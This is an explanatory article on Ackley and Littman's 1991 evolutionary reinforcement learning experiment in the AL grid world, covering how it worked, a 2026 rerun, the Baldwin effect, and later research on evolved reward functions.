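# Ackley and Littman's 1991 experiment: evolved goals that guide learning

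## How evolution was made to set the goals of learning

Evolutionary reinforcement learning (ERL) is an algorithm that uses simulated evolution to set both a creature's behaviour at birth and the goals that guide its learning. David Ackley and Michael Littman devised it at Bellcore, the research laboratory of the regional American telephone companies. They described it in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, a chapter of the conference volume *Artificial Life II*, which later writers date to 1991 or 1992. They tested it in AL, a simulated grid world where learning creatures look for plants and try to escape carnivores. The work belongs to artificial life, a field that studies evolution and other processes of life by simulating them. Writers on AI safety have since cited it as an early example of a system that learns by pursuing goals no programmer wrote.

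Learning methods differ in how much the teacher has to know. In supervised learning, the teacher supplies the correct answer and the learner stores it. In reinforcement learning, the teacher only rewards or punishes each attempt, so the learner has to find correct answers by trial before it can store them. Ackley and Littman's *Generalization and scaling in reinforcement learning* (1989) opens with this contrast. Ackley later told the journalist Kevin Kelly that he had been looking for the least informative teacher possible and thought he had found it in death, a conversation Kelly reports in *Out of Control*.

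Natural selection makes the genes of creatures that die young rarer and the genes of creatures that reproduce more common. An individual can't learn from its own death, which comes too late and doesn't reveal which of its many moves was the mistake. If birth and death were the only feedback from outside, then, a creature could learn nothing from outside feedback during its life. Ackley and Littman got around this by putting the missing reward inside the creature. Each one inherits a fixed way of scoring its own situation and learns from the rise and fall of that score. Over the generations, selection can weed out ways of scoring that lead creatures to learn the wrong things.

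According to Kelly, Bellcore allowed the work because it saw evolution as a kind of computation, and a telephone network is essentially a large distributed computer.

### Two networks and one genome

The simplest neural network multiplies each number in its input by its own weight, adds the products and squeezes the sum into the range between 0 and 1, usually with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Training a network means changing its weights, which changes the output it gives for the same input.

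Each adaptive creature in AL, called an agent, has two networks. The action network turns what the agent senses into a move. The evaluation network turns the same input into a single number that scores how good the present situation is. Mitchell and Forrest's *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (1993) gives "being near food is good" as an example of what the evaluation weights can express. Those weights stay fixed from birth to death, while the action weights change with experience.

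The genome holds the evaluation weights and the starting values of the action weights. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026), a reconstruction of AL with public code, each network has a single layer and 28 inputs. The evaluation network has one output and the action network has two, so 84 weights specify a newborn, 28 for its goals and 56 for its inborn behaviour.

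ERL is Darwinian throughout, so offspring do not inherit learned weights. An offspring gets its parent's genome, with mutations, and that genome still holds the action weights the parent started life with. If an agent spends its life learning to walk towards plants, its young have to learn this again, though they start with nearly the same goals and so find the same behaviour rewarding. In a separate experiment, Ackley and Littman built a Lamarckian system, in which parents pass on what they acquired. Kelly describes it as a population of about a million on a parallel computer, and says that on complicated problems it found solutions almost twice as good as those of its Darwinian counterpart.

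AL also differs from the usual genetic algorithm, a program that breeds solutions to a problem. As Mitchell and Forrest describe it, the program computes the fitness of each candidate solution, lets the fitter ones leave more copies, alters the copies by mutation and crossover (an exchange of parts between two parents), and repeats the process. AL has no step that computes fitness. An agent that finds food and avoids carnivores lives long enough to reproduce, and its fitness is the outcome of everything that happened to it.

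One of Kelly's stories, which has no published numbers behind it, suggests why this matters. Ackley edited the genes of some very successful evolved creatures so that they could exploit resources that none had evolved to use. The edited creatures did better individually than all their predecessors, but their population stayed smaller, and Ackley doubted that it would last more than 300 generations. A designer who scored creatures on individual success would have picked the edited ones.

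### One time step

Within each time step of an agent's life, events follow a fixed order:

1. The agent senses its surroundings and its own state. Call this input x(t).
2. The evaluation network turns the input into a score, E(x(t)).
3. The program subtracts the previous score, which gives r = E(x(t)) − E(x(t−1)).
4. A positive r counts as a reward for the move the agent has just made, and a negative r as a punishment.
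5. The learning rule changes the action network's weights accordingly.
6. The changed action network picks the next move.

The reward is the change in score from one step to the next, so an agent is rewarded only for improvement. It gets nothing for staying in an excellent spot, but it gets a reward for any move that slightly improves a terrible one. A newborn has no earlier score to compare with, so its first move comes from inherited weights alone.

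The signal is crude because it credits the last move with everything that has changed since. If a carnivore comes into view just as the agent steps towards a plant, the step may be punished even though it didn't cause the carnivore to appear. A move that helps only ten steps later gets no credit at the time unless the evaluation network already scores the stages in between as progress. Learning therefore depends a good deal on whether evolution has found weights that favour intermediate stages, such as being near food, as well as having eaten.

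### How a punishment becomes a lesson

A training program ordinarily corrects a network by comparing its output with the right answer and adjusting each weight to reduce the difference. Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate those adjustments. Reinforcement doesn't provide a right answer, so the program has to construct one. Ackley and Littman published a method for doing this in 1989, called complementary reinforcement back-propagation (CRBP). When they tested it, they wrote the reward function themselves. In ERL, the inherited evaluation network supplies the rewards.

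Each output unit of the network produces a number s between 0 and 1. CRBP then draws a random bit o, which is 1 with probability s. In AL the action network has two output units, and the four combinations of their bits correspond to the four directions of movement. Because the bits are random, an agent can try different moves in the same situation. If a reward follows, CRBP treats the bits it drew as the right answer, so the error is o − s and the same move becomes more likely. If a punishment follows, it treats the opposite bits as the right answer, so the error is (1 − o) − s.

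Aiming at the opposite output is a guess, and Ackley and Littman present it as an assumption. A punishment shows only that the output was wrong. With four possible moves, three others remain, and the complement is one of them. A more cautious rule would push s away from o without aiming at a particular target, using an error of s − o. Both rules push in the same direction, but with different force. Suppose a unit with s = 0.8 produces a 1 and is punished. The complement rule gives an error of −0.8 and the cautious rule −0.2. If s had been 0.2, the errors would have been −0.2 and −0.8. CRBP therefore makes a large correction when a habitual output is punished and a small one when a rare output is, which seems sensible for a creature that has to drop bad habits quickly.

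The 1989 algorithm learns more slowly from punishment than from reward. In the published simulations, the rate for punishment is a tenth of the rate for reward. The algorithm also stretches the probabilities, so that a unit can become fully predictable before s reaches 0 or 1. With the published setting, a unit with s above 0.75 always produces a 1.

Rehearsal is the refinement that matters most for AL. After each update, CRBP runs the network on the same input again and draws new output bits. It keeps training until the network repeats the rewarded output or, after a punishment, produces a different one. One experience can therefore produce several updates, and Ackley and Littman report that this improved performance significantly with little overhead. The 2026 version limits the loop to 20 rounds. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also give an update formula for a second kind of agent, which has a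 list of soft if-then rules instead of an action network. That formula uses the cautious option, making a punished move less likely without training the agent toward the move's complement.

Ackley and Littman had also compared CRBP, which trains a network, with a table that stores the best move for every situation. In one task, the correct output was all ones if most of the input bits were ones, and all zeros otherwise. Each extra bit multiplied the table's learning time by about 4.2 and CRBP's by about 1.6, so CRBP became the faster method at around six bits. An agent in AL has far more inputs than that and will never meet most of its possible situations, so it has to apply what it learns from one plant to the next.

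### The world the agents live in

Mitchell and Forrest describe the 1991 world as a two-dimensional lattice of food, predators, hiding places and other things. An agent's only action is to move to one of the four neighbouring sites, and everything else, including eating and being eaten, follows from where it moves. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo complain that the 1991 chapter reports few exact settings, omits the learning rates, and provides neither code nor a formal description of the networks' inputs. They had to choose a full set of values themselves and do not mark which ones, if any, come from the original.

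| Feature | Rule in the 1991 world | Setting in the 2026 program |
|---|---|---|
| World | Two-dimensional grid | 100 × 100 cells, walled at the edge |
| Sight | Limited visual range | 4 cells for agents, 6 for carnivores |
| Energy | Eating restores it; too little means death | Maximum 100; a move costs 0.3, a plant gives 100, meat gives 50 |
| Injury | Predators can kill an agent | Health starts from a maximum of 1.0; a carnivore or a wall takes off 0.1 |
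| Reproduction | Cloning with mutation, or crossover between two nearby agents, given enough energy | Needs 60 units of energy and costs 50; mutation rate 0.05 |
| Learning | No published learning rate | Learning rate 0.05 |

With the 2026 settings, a full store of energy lasts for about 333 moves, and eating a single plant takes a starving agent past the threshold for reproduction. Ten injuries kill an agent in full health. Plants sprout at random wherever they are not too crowded. Carnivores follow fixed rules and do not learn. They move before the agents in each step, chase any agent within range, and wander when they see none. They also eat corpses, as agents can. An agent can hide by climbing a tree, but it cannot travel until it comes down into an empty neighbouring cell. Carnivores see two cells further than agents do, so one can be closing in before the agent can sense it, and no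 inherited goal can reward an agent for avoiding a danger it does not sense.

The 2026 agent has six sensors in each of the four directions, one each for empty cells, walls, plants, trees, carnivores and other agents. Each sensor responds to the nearest thing of its type along a straight line, so the agent cannot sense a plant one step away on the diagonal. Four more inputs carry the agent's health, its energy, whether it is in a tree, and a constant 1.

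Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also restate the task in textbook terms, with a constant reward for every step an agent survives. This reward is an observer's description of what a successful agent achieves. The learning rule uses only the change in the agent's own score, not this reward.

### A plant three cells away

A small calculation illustrates how inherited goals guide learning. It uses the sensor scaling from the 2026 program and invented evaluation weights.

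When a plant is d cells away, a plant sensor gives 1 − 0.5 × (d − 1)/3, which falls from 1 in the next cell to 0.5 at four cells, the limit of sight. A plant three cells to the east gives an input of 0.667, and one two cells away gives 0.833. Suppose the agent has inherited an evaluation weight of +2 for this sensor, and nothing else changes. Before it steps east, its score is σ(2 × 0.667) = 0.791. Afterwards, it is σ(2 × 0.833) = 0.841. The score rises, so the step is rewarded, and rehearsal makes the agent more likely to step east when it next senses a plant there. The size of the rise, 0.05, does not matter, because CRBP uses only the sign of the reinforcement.

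Eating the plant is more complicated. When the agent stands next to it, the score is σ(2) = 0.881. If the agent then eats the plant and no other is in sight, the plant sensor drops to 0 and the score to 0.5, so the agent is punished for eating unless the weight on its energy sensor is large enough to make up for the loss. If the energy sensor runs from 0 to 1, an agent that was close to starving gains nearly a full unit of energy, and a weight a little above 2 is enough. An agent that was already three-quarters full gains only 0.25 and would need a weight above 8. Even for an agent this simple, evolution has to find a whole set of goals that work together.

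The evaluation network also cannot represent some goals. The sigmoid never reverses the order of two sums, and the learning rule does not use the size of the change, so a single-layer evaluation network works as a plain weighted sum. It can represent "plants are good" and "energy is good", but not "being near plants is good only when energy is low", because the plant weight is the same whether the agent is hungry or full.

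If the agent has a weight of −2 instead, the same step east lowers the score from 0.209 to 0.159, and the punishment trains the agent away from the move that would have fed it. The learning rule works as before, but the agent gets steadily better at avoiding food. Experience cannot correct the −2, because evaluation weights do not change during life. Unless its inborn habits keep it fed in spite of its goals, the agent starves before it has the energy to reproduce, so it does not pass on its weight of −2.

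## Which populations survived, in 1991 and in a 2026 rerun

To find out how much evolution and learning each contribute to survival, Ackley and Littman ran AL with one or both of them switched off. Mitchell, in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, describes five conditions:

- **Evolution and learning:** the full ERL algorithm.
- **Learning alone:** agents start with random weights in both networks and learn during life, but they do not reproduce, so there is no mutation, crossover or selection across generations.
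- **Evolution alone:** agents reproduce and their genomes mutate, but the action weights stay as they were at birth. The evaluation network has no effect on behaviour.
- **Fixed random weights:** agents act on random networks that neither learn nor evolve.
- **Random walk:** agents ignore their senses and move at random.

Ackley and Littman ran each condition 100 times. A run ended when the last agent died or after a million steps, and they recorded how long the population lasted.

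Populations with both evolution and learning lasted longest, followed closely by those with learning alone. Populations with evolution alone did far worse, and about 60% of them were extinct by step 1,500. They did hardly better than populations with fixed random weights, and both did considerably worse than the random walk.

Agents with working senses did worse than agents that ignored them, probably because a network with random weights tends to repeat the same action. If its weights send an agent into a wall, the agent senses much the same thing at the next step and walks into the wall again, whereas a random walker soon turns away.

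### Why evolution needed learning

Ackley and Littman's explanation, which Mitchell quotes, was that "it is easier to generate a good evaluation function than a good action function". In other words, random weights are more likely to give an agent useful goals than useful behaviour. An agent with useful goals can then learn useful behaviour.

A rough estimate for the task of approaching a single plant shows why this could be true. It assumes that each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative. The evaluation network needs a positive weight on each of its four plant sensors, one per direction, which has a 1 in 16 chance. The action network has to set two output bits correctly for each direction, so it needs eight weights with the right sign, which has a 1 in 256 chance. Among 100 random agents, about six would have the right goals and probably none would have the right behaviour.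 The estimate leaves out eating, carnivores and agents that get only some directions right.

Mitchell presents the explanation as speculation, and the five conditions do not test it directly. Time may matter as much, because learning changes an agent after every step, while selection works only through births and deaths. Most of the evolution-only populations died out before selection had much time to work.

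Despite the name, agents in the "learning alone" population also have goals, but these are random. Some agents learn to avoid food and starve, so the population lasts only if others happen to start with goals that help them survive. If the agents never reproduce, as in Mitchell's description, the population lasts only as long as its longest-lived founder. That makes its close second place impressive, but it also complicates the comparison with full ERL, which had births as well as inherited goals. A better test of inheritance would let the learners reproduce but give every newborn random weights.

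### The 2026 rerun

Besides the missing settings and code, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo criticise the 1991 chapter for having no variance estimates, confidence intervals or significance tests. They ran their open-source version 4,000 times for each condition, using the same set of starting worlds for all conditions. They stopped every trial at 2,000 steps because their hardware was limited.

They also tested their rule-based agents. Their results for all eight conditions were:

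| Condition | Mean survival (steps) | Median survival (steps) | Populations alive at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks, evolution and learning | 1,075 | 888 | 12% |
| Networks, learning alone | 1,015 | 844 | 9% |
| Networks, fixed random weights | 905 | 799 | 3% |
| Random walk | 864 | 766 | 3% |
| Networks, evolution alone | 837 | 748 | 2% |
| Rules, evolution and learning | 1,277 | 1,124 | 23% |
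| Rules, learning alone | 1,149 | 980 | 14% |
| Rules, evolution alone | 1,013 | 891 | 6% |

In the means, a population still alive at the end counts as having lasted 2,000 steps. More populations survived to the end in the better conditions, so this cap probably makes the differences between conditions look smaller than they would in longer trials.

In the 2026 rerun, the three main conditions ranked in the same order as in 1991: evolution and learning together, then learning alone, then evolution alone. The gap between the first two was about 61 steps, and is unlikely to be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard errors, is roughly 40 to 81 steps, assuming the two sets of trials are independent.

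Detecting such a small gap between ERL and learning alone took thousands of trials. With 100 trials per condition, as in 1991, the standard error of the difference would have been about 67 steps, larger than the gap. A small advantage over 100 runs, reported without a statistical test, was therefore weak evidence. This does not show that the original advantage was noise, because the 1991 runs could last up to a million steps and may have varied quite differently. The gap between ERL and evolution alone was 239 steps in the rerun, large enough to detect even with 100 trials.

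The rerun matches the 1991 results less well for the weaker conditions. Evolution alone again did worse than the random walk, but fixed random weights did better than the random walk by about 42 steps, after doing considerably worse in 1991. Neither the agents with fixed random weights nor the random walkers learn or evolve, so the reversal probably comes from the world or from how the networks were set up. The penalty for hitting a wall or the size of the starting weights could be enough to cause it.

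Populations with evolution alone also survived 69 fewer steps than those with fixed random weights. In the rerun, evolution lengthened survival when agents could learn and shortened it when they could not. The benefit to learners fits Ackley and Littman's explanation, because inherited goals can help only agents that learn from them. That explanation does not account for the harm to agents that could not learn, which Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo do not discuss. They note only that populations with learning alone survived longer than those with evolution alone, as in 1991.

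### Why the rules did better

The rule-based agents did better than the network agents in every matching condition. When both had evolution and learning, the rule-based agents lasted 202 steps longer on average. Rule-based agents that learned but did not evolve outlasted the full neural version of ERL by 74 steps. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo conclude that the form of an agent's policy can matter more for survival than adding evolution.

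One possible advantage of rules is that they can reward both approaching a plant and eating it, which a single-layer evaluation network has trouble doing. In a list of two rules, the first could give a high score whenever energy is high, and the second could give a moderate score for being near a plant when energy is low. A hungry agent would then be rewarded for approaching the plant and again for eating it. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo leave the interpretation of individual agents to future work, so it is unknown whether the successful agents had rules like these.

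The 202 steps also cannot be credited to any one change, because the rule-based agents choose moves and score situations differently and use an adapted learning rule.

### How close the rerun is to the original

The 2026 program's networks at least match the size of the 1991 agents' networks, which had 84 weights according to Mitchell. Mitchell adds that the original genome stored each weight in four bits, so the weights took up 336 bits in all and each could have only 16 values.

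Much of the rest is guesswork, and food supply, injuries and the energy needed to reproduce all affect how long a population lasts. The 2026 world seems to have been harsher. In 1991, about 40% of the evolution-only populations survived to step 1,500, while in the rerun only 2% survived to step 2,000.

The learning rule may differ too. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo say they rebuilt the neural agents as closely as possible to the original, but they give an update formula only for the rule-based agents. That formula is a modified version of CRBP, and they describe it as the same style of update that the neural agents use. Readers have to consult the code to see exactly how the neural agents learned.

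The two experiments agree on the main order despite these differences, which suggests that the order does not depend on one exact set of values. The differences also make it hard to interpret the results that disagree, because a disagreement could come from a flaw in the 1991 experiment, a choice made in 2026, or the shorter trials.

### How much selection can do in 2,000 steps

A trial in the 2026 rerun lasts about six times as long as an agent can live on one full store of energy. Generations can be much shorter than that lifespan, since an agent can reproduce after eating a single plant. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo do not report how many generations a typical trial contained, and half of their ERL populations were extinct by step 888.

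Selection can improve a population within a few generations if the useful genes are already present. Suppose that 1 founder in 16 has the right goals for approaching plants, as in the count above, and that such agents leave twice as many offspring as the others. Ignoring mutation, they make up just over half of the population after four generations. If 1 founder in 256 has the right behaviour, reaching that share takes eight generations, and a small founding population may not contain such an agent at all. With these invented numbers, selection could improve a population's goals within a short trial but would have little time to improve its inborn behaviour. That would give ERL a modest advantage over learning alone, much like the one in the rerun.

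Weaker or slower effects need longer runs. In *Evolution isn't over until you click stop*, Olson (2013) describes how he almost concluded from a simulation that random attacks do not cause swarming to evolve. When he ran it longer, he found that they do, but very weakly. He complains that many papers dismiss an evolutionary algorithm after only 100 or 200 generations.

The same caution applies to AL. According to Kelly in *Out of Control*, successful individuals in the original world could live for 25,000 steps, more than twelve times the length of a 2026 trial. The rerun can therefore test only how populations get through their earliest period. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo leave to future work the changes that Ackley and Littman reported over millions of steps.

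### Survival of the population as a measure

Both experiments measure a strategy's success by how long its population lasts, not by how well its members do. Selection in AL favours genes whose carriers leave more descendants, but it does not directly favour populations that last.

Ackley's hand-edited creatures were fitter as individuals but fewer in number. A small population is more exposed to bad luck, since a few carnivores or a local shortage of plants can kill a large share of it. The edited genes might well have made the population die out sooner, even though they made individuals fitter.

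The episode is weaker evidence than Kelly claims. He presents it as the first testable proof that what is best for an individual may not be best for its species, but by his own account the edited populations never died out, and the limit of 300 generations was only Ackley's guess. Kelly also does not say why the numbers stayed low.

For each of the five conditions, time to extinction measures how long the population lasted, which depends on more than how well its individual members survived. A population can last a long time because its members are good at finding food, because they reproduce quickly, or because they vary enough that no single danger kills them all. In the rerun, evolution alone did worse than fixed random weights, but the evolved agents were not necessarily worse at feeding themselves. They may have used too much energy on offspring, since each birth takes half of a full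 store, or become so alike that they shared the same fatal habit. Records of individual lifespans, births and population size would help distinguish these explanations.

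## The long run: goals give way to instinct, and the population dies out

Ackley and Littman stopped each run in the main experiment at a million steps, but they later let one successful population continue. It died out after millions of steps. By then its agents were born with habits that their ancestors had needed to learn, and some of the goals that had guided that learning had gone wrong.

### How learning can turn into instinct

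In the Baldwin effect, a trait that individuals first had to learn becomes inborn through ordinary selection. The effect is named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, although Turney points out in *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* that Baldwin, Morgan and Osborn each arrived at the idea in 1896.

Turney's example is a short-necked animal that stretches to reach the leaves of a tall tree. In Lamarck's theory, the young inherit some of the length the parent gained by stretching. That would require a mechanism for rewriting the parent's genes to match its changed body. Under the Baldwin effect, the young inherit only the ability to stretch. Good stretchers eat well and have more young, which gives the population time to evolve longer necks by mutation and selection.

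Selection eventually favours the inborn trait because learning takes energy, depends on having the right experiences, and leaves a young animal vulnerable until it has finished. For example, an animal that has to learn by trial and error that snakes are dangerous may die the first time it makes a mistake.

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, showed the effect in a simple simulation. Each organism has a network with 20 possible connections, and only one of the 2^20 (about a million) ways of setting them is useful. A gene can fix a connection as present, fix it as absent, or leave it to learning. An organism gets 1,000 attempts during its life to guess the settings that its genes leave open, and the sooner it succeeds, the fitter it is. The population never found the solution without learning, but with learning it did so after producing far fewer than a million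 organisms.

Learning helps because it lets selection favor organisms that are only partly correct. An organism with ten connections fixed correctly and ten left open has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the rest right on each guess, and about a 62% chance over 1,000 guesses. Without learning, an organism with ten correct genes is no fitter than one with none, so selection can't favor any organism until all 20 are correct at once. Even then, mating with almost any other organism would break up the set. Hinton and Nowlan report that a perfect organism would have, on average, less than one perfect offspring without learning and more than one with it.

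Their model was less effective at turning the last few learned settings into inborn ones. An organism with two open settings needs only about four guesses on average, so fixing those settings in the genes saves it almost no guessing. Mitchell and Forrest report that organisms with all 20 connections fixed correctly did appear, but selection for the last few was very weak. They note that there is little pressure to make a trait inborn if it is too easy to learn.

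Learning has obvious disadvantages in AL. A newborn that does not yet walk towards plants uses energy on every wrong move, and one that has to learn about carnivores must survive its first meetings with them.

In a footnote to their paper, Hinton and Nowlan come close to describing what Ackley and Littman would later find. They write that an organism can learn only if it can recognise success, so some traits that are now inborn may once have been goals of its ancestors. They thank Ackley, among others, for discussions.

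### Reading selection from the genes

Ackley and Littman looked for the Baldwin effect by measuring how much the agents' genes varied. Mutation alters all genes, but selection removes only the harmful changes. Changes therefore accumulate in genes that have stopped mattering, while those that still matter vary little across the population.

This can happen quickly. If a gene has a 5% chance of mutating at each birth, then without selection about half of all lines of descent would carry at least one mutation in it after 14 generations. If even successful agents lived for only about 25,000 steps, as Kelly reports, a million steps would cover at least 40 generations.

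Mitchell and Forrest report that, among the genes that deal with food, the evaluation genes were fairly constant across the population in earlier generations, while the action genes varied more. Later in the run, this pattern reversed.

Ackley and Littman interpreted this as a version of the Baldwin effect. At first, agents had to learn to approach food, and they could do so only if their goals rewarded it. Their inborn behaviour could vary because learning made up for its faults. Agents born with better behaviour still had an advantage, so the inborn habit of approaching food spread. Once newborns had the habit, a mutation in the food goal did less harm, and selection no longer removed it.

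The reversal is stronger evidence than a change in one set of genes would have been. One family can take over a small population by luck, and because agents can reproduce by cloning, all of that family's genes spread together, including those that don't affect its success. Such a takeover would make both sets of genes more uniform, so it would not by itself explain why the evaluation genes became more variable while the action genes became more uniform.

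Chance could still produce such a pattern in a single population, especially if only a dozen weights deal with plants, as in the 2026 program. A gene can also vary without the goal being lost. If the plant weight ranges from 1 to 6 across the population, it varies a lot, but every agent still treats being near plants as good.

A more direct test would be to switch off learning in copies of the population from an early and a late stage. If instinct had replaced learning, the late agents would still find food and the early ones would do much worse.

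Mitchell and Forrest count the result as a demonstration of the Baldwin effect, but add that it had not been fully analysed and that its strength was unknown. Belew had already studied Hinton and Nowlan's model more closely, analysing in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture* why it behaves as it does and how sensitive it is to several key settings. The same analysis would be much harder for AL, which has far more settings, many of them unpublished.

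### How a bad goal can hide from selection

The food genes suggest that selection for a useful goal had weakened. With carnivores, Ackley and Littman found agents that behaved well even though their evaluation networks were badly adapted. They wrote that the action network had "apparently shielded the maladapted learning network from the fitness function". Damoulas, Cos-Aguilera and colleagues quote this passage in *Valency for Adaptive Homeostatic Agents*. Here "learning network" means the evaluation network, and "fitness function" loosely means selection.

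Shielding begins with a useful goal. Early agents can learn to avoid carnivores if their evaluation weights make a nearby carnivore lower the score. Over generations, mutation and selection produce agents that evade carnivores from birth. An agent born with this instinct and a mutated carnivore goal survives about as well as its neighbours and passes the mutation on. More mutations follow, and some turn the weight from negative to positive, so that a nearby carnivore raises the score.

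Learning then discourages the agent from escaping carnivores. Suppose a carnivore is two cells away and the agent sidesteps and loses sight of it, while nothing else changes. On the 2026 sensor scale, a carnivore weight of −2 makes the agent's score rise from 0.159 to 0.5, which rewards the escape. If the weight is +2, the score falls from 0.841 to 0.5, and the agent is punished for the same move.

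A wrong goal can therefore weaken the instinct that hides it from selection. CRBP makes its largest corrections when it punishes a habitual move, and instinctive moves are habitual from birth. The wrong goal can last only if this damage comes too late or too rarely to affect selection much. An agent may reproduce several times before it unlearns its instinct to evade carnivores, or the instinct may keep it so far from them that it seldom sees one.

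A strong instinct also limits what an agent can learn, because CRBP lets a habitual move become fully predictable. An agent that always flees never tries walking towards a carnivore, so it never gets the reward its bad goal would give.

Turney argues that no animal can aim directly at fitness, because it is too hard to work out how each action will affect it. Animals pursue simpler goals instead, such as finding sweet, fatty food, and whether those goals improve their fitness depends on the environment. Shielding adds another way for a goal to fail. The goal of avoiding carnivores can decay while the carnivores remain just as dangerous, because the agents' survival no longer depends on that goal.

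### Why the population died out

Shielding alone cannot explain the extinction, because bad goals do little harm while the inborn evasion still works. Something would have had to damage that evasion as well.

Mutation could have removed the instinct to avoid carnivores in some agents. Their ancestors could have relearned the skill, but these agents had goals that would teach them to approach carnivores, so they would probably have died young. As long as other agents kept the instinct, their offspring could replace the ones that died. Bad goals may therefore have made the population more fragile without causing it to die out.

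The extinction has many other possible causes. LaBar and Adami, who study why populations go extinct, list genetic, demographic, environmental and ecological factors, and add that chance probably plays a part. In AL, a local shortage of plants or a cluster of carnivores could have wiped out a population that was already small.

Any population on a finite grid with no newcomers will also die out eventually, because there is always some chance of a run of bad luck long enough to kill every agent. The extinction therefore needs no special explanation. The bad goals may have made it come sooner, but we can't tell from one population. A better experiment would restart the late population many times, restore the early evaluation genes in half of the runs, and compare how long the two groups lasted.

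### Learning in a changing world

Damoulas and colleagues dispute Ackley and Littman's view that an inborn skill makes the ability to learn it unnecessary. They argue that inborn behaviour can become deadly if the environment keeps changing, so agents are safer inheriting goals and learning the behaviour for themselves.

They tested this with agents that have one or two internal drives, such as energy, each measured on a scale from 0.1 to 1.0. Each action raises a drive by 0.1, lowers it by 0.1 or has no effect, and a successful agent fills its drives and keeps them full. Some agents inherit a reward function and learn during life which actions to prefer, while others inherit the preferences themselves and do not learn.

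In a constant world with one drive, evolution produced agents with perfect scores both with and without learning, but the learners needed fewer generations to do well. With two drives and strict scoring, evolution alone had not produced a perfect agent after 50,000 generations. The researchers then reversed the effects of actions in every generation. The learners still reached perfect scores, while the fitness of the non-learners stayed low and unstable. Even when the reversals came once every 600 generations, each one caused a sudden drop in the non-learners' fitness.

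The design gave learning some large advantages. Learners had at least 10,000 cycles of practice before scoring began, so their mistakes during practice did not lower their scores, whereas an agent in AL has to learn while it is hungry and in danger. The reversals changed what each action did but not which drive levels were good, so an inherited goal remained correct. Because the learners inherited no behaviour, they had no instincts that could shield a bad goal from selection. The experiment supports the claim that agents in a changing world need to learn, but it does not test whether AL's agents would have kept their goals in such a world.

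Good carnivore goals might have lasted if carnivores had changed their tactics every few generations. Agents would then have had to keep learning how to escape, and selection would have kept removing bad carnivore goals. AL's carnivores follow fixed rules, so the same inborn skill can work for the whole run. The worst case would be a sudden change after a long stable period, because the instinct would fail when the goals needed to learn a replacement had already decayed.

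### Later simulations

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo did not test either effect in their 2026 rerun, since they ran short trials and compared only survival. Batali and Grundy's 1996 simulation of the evolution of motivation offers some support. According to Damoulas and colleagues, it also involved action genes that shield the genes for goals.

Downing, in *Heterochronous Neural Baldwinism*, gives reasons to treat AL as an unusually easy case for learned skills to become inborn. He writes that simulations often show learning helping a population to evolve, but that it is harder to get learned skills to become inborn. Drawing on work by Mayley, he says this requires learning to have significant drawbacks and genes to correspond fairly closely to traits. In AL the correspondence is very close. Each action gene sets the starting value of one weight, and learning changes that same weight, so a mutation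 can produce the value that an agent would otherwise have had to learn.

The human genome, by contrast, has no room to record what each synapse has learned. Downing puts it at about 25,000 genes and the human brain at about 100 trillion synapses. In his simulation, a genetically controlled process tuned the networks before birth, and they then learned from examples, with a fitness penalty for the effort of learning. Some of the tuning moved from after birth to before it. The genes specified how to produce useful starting weights, so the networks had less to learn.

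## From evolved rewards to learned objectives in AI

In AL, selection shaped the goals and a separate learning rule used them. Researchers have since built other systems in which a slow search produces the reward for a fast learner. Similar questions have come up in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

### Agents that unlearned mating

An agent in AL decides only where to move, not whether to reproduce. If agents can choose whether to reproduce, learning can lead them to avoid mating altogether, as Griffioen, Smit and Eiben found in *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure* (2008).

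Their agents live on a 200 × 200 grid with 8,000 edible plants and 10,000 poisonous ones, and must find out which to eat. Each agent picks its actions with a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about its surroundings. At some branches it chooses at random, with odds weighted by two sets of preferences. It inherits one set, which stays fixed for life, and learns the other, which it does not pass on to its offspring. To mate, one agent must propose and another must accept, and each parent then gives a third of its energy to the child.

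At first, the reward for an action was the energy the agent gained or lost by it, which seems sensible because an agent without energy dies. With evolution alone, the population died out after about 1,000 steps. Agents started the run at ages of up to 365 steps and could not mate before 1,000, so there were hardly any births for selection to act on. Learning kept the population alive for much longer, but by step 15,000 it had nearly disappeared because the agents had learned not to mate. Mating was usually the most heavily punished action because agents gave away a third of their energy when they mated. They still mated occasionally, since each agent had to try mating before it could learn to avoid it, and the learning rule made some choices at random. But an agent reproduced only about once every 3,000 steps, while the average age was about 1,000.

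Griffioen and colleagues then gave mating a fixed reward, however much energy it used. They tried values of 0, 10,000 and 1,000,000, and the population survived. Even a reward of zero was enough, because every other action except eating used energy and so counted as a punishment. With higher rewards, agents also learned more quickly to choose edible plants.

The researchers set these values by hand, so the experiment shows why selection would favour a reward for mating, but not that selection would find one. They suggest future work that puts the value in the genome.

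Learning also had drawbacks. Many surviving agents saved energy by doing nothing instead of eating better. In a milder world, where a poisonous plant took away only as much energy as an edible one gave, evolution alone could sustain a population. That population evolved to avoid poison faster than one whose agents also learned during life. Learning had kept badly adapted agents alive, which slowed the removal of their genes. Griffioen and colleagues call this the hiding effect, in which learned behaviour hides bad inborn behaviour. It differs from AL's shielding, in which good inborn behaviour hid a bad goal.

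### Rewards with and without a target

A designer who knows what a learner should achieve can test candidate rewards directly. Houthooft and colleagues (2018), in *Evolved Policy Gradients*, evolved a loss function, a formula that scores behaviour and that the learner tries to make as low as possible. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The program makes many slightly altered copies of the current loss function.
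2. For each copy, an agent with random starting weights practises a task, such as making a simulated robot hop, and learns by reducing that loss.
3. The program measures how well the trained agent does the task, using a reward that the researchers wrote.
4. It shifts the loss function towards the alterations whose agents did best.

On several tasks, agents trained with the evolved loss learned faster than agents trained with a standard method. The loss also worked on some tasks outside the range used to evolve it.

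Unlike AL, this method has an explicit target in the third step. Every agent also starts from random weights, so it has no inborn behaviour that could compensate for a bad loss function. Early on, Houthooft and colleagues mixed in a standard loss to get learning started. Faults in the evolved loss mattered less while agents learned mostly from the standard one. The researchers gradually phased out the standard loss, after which agents depended on the evolved loss alone.

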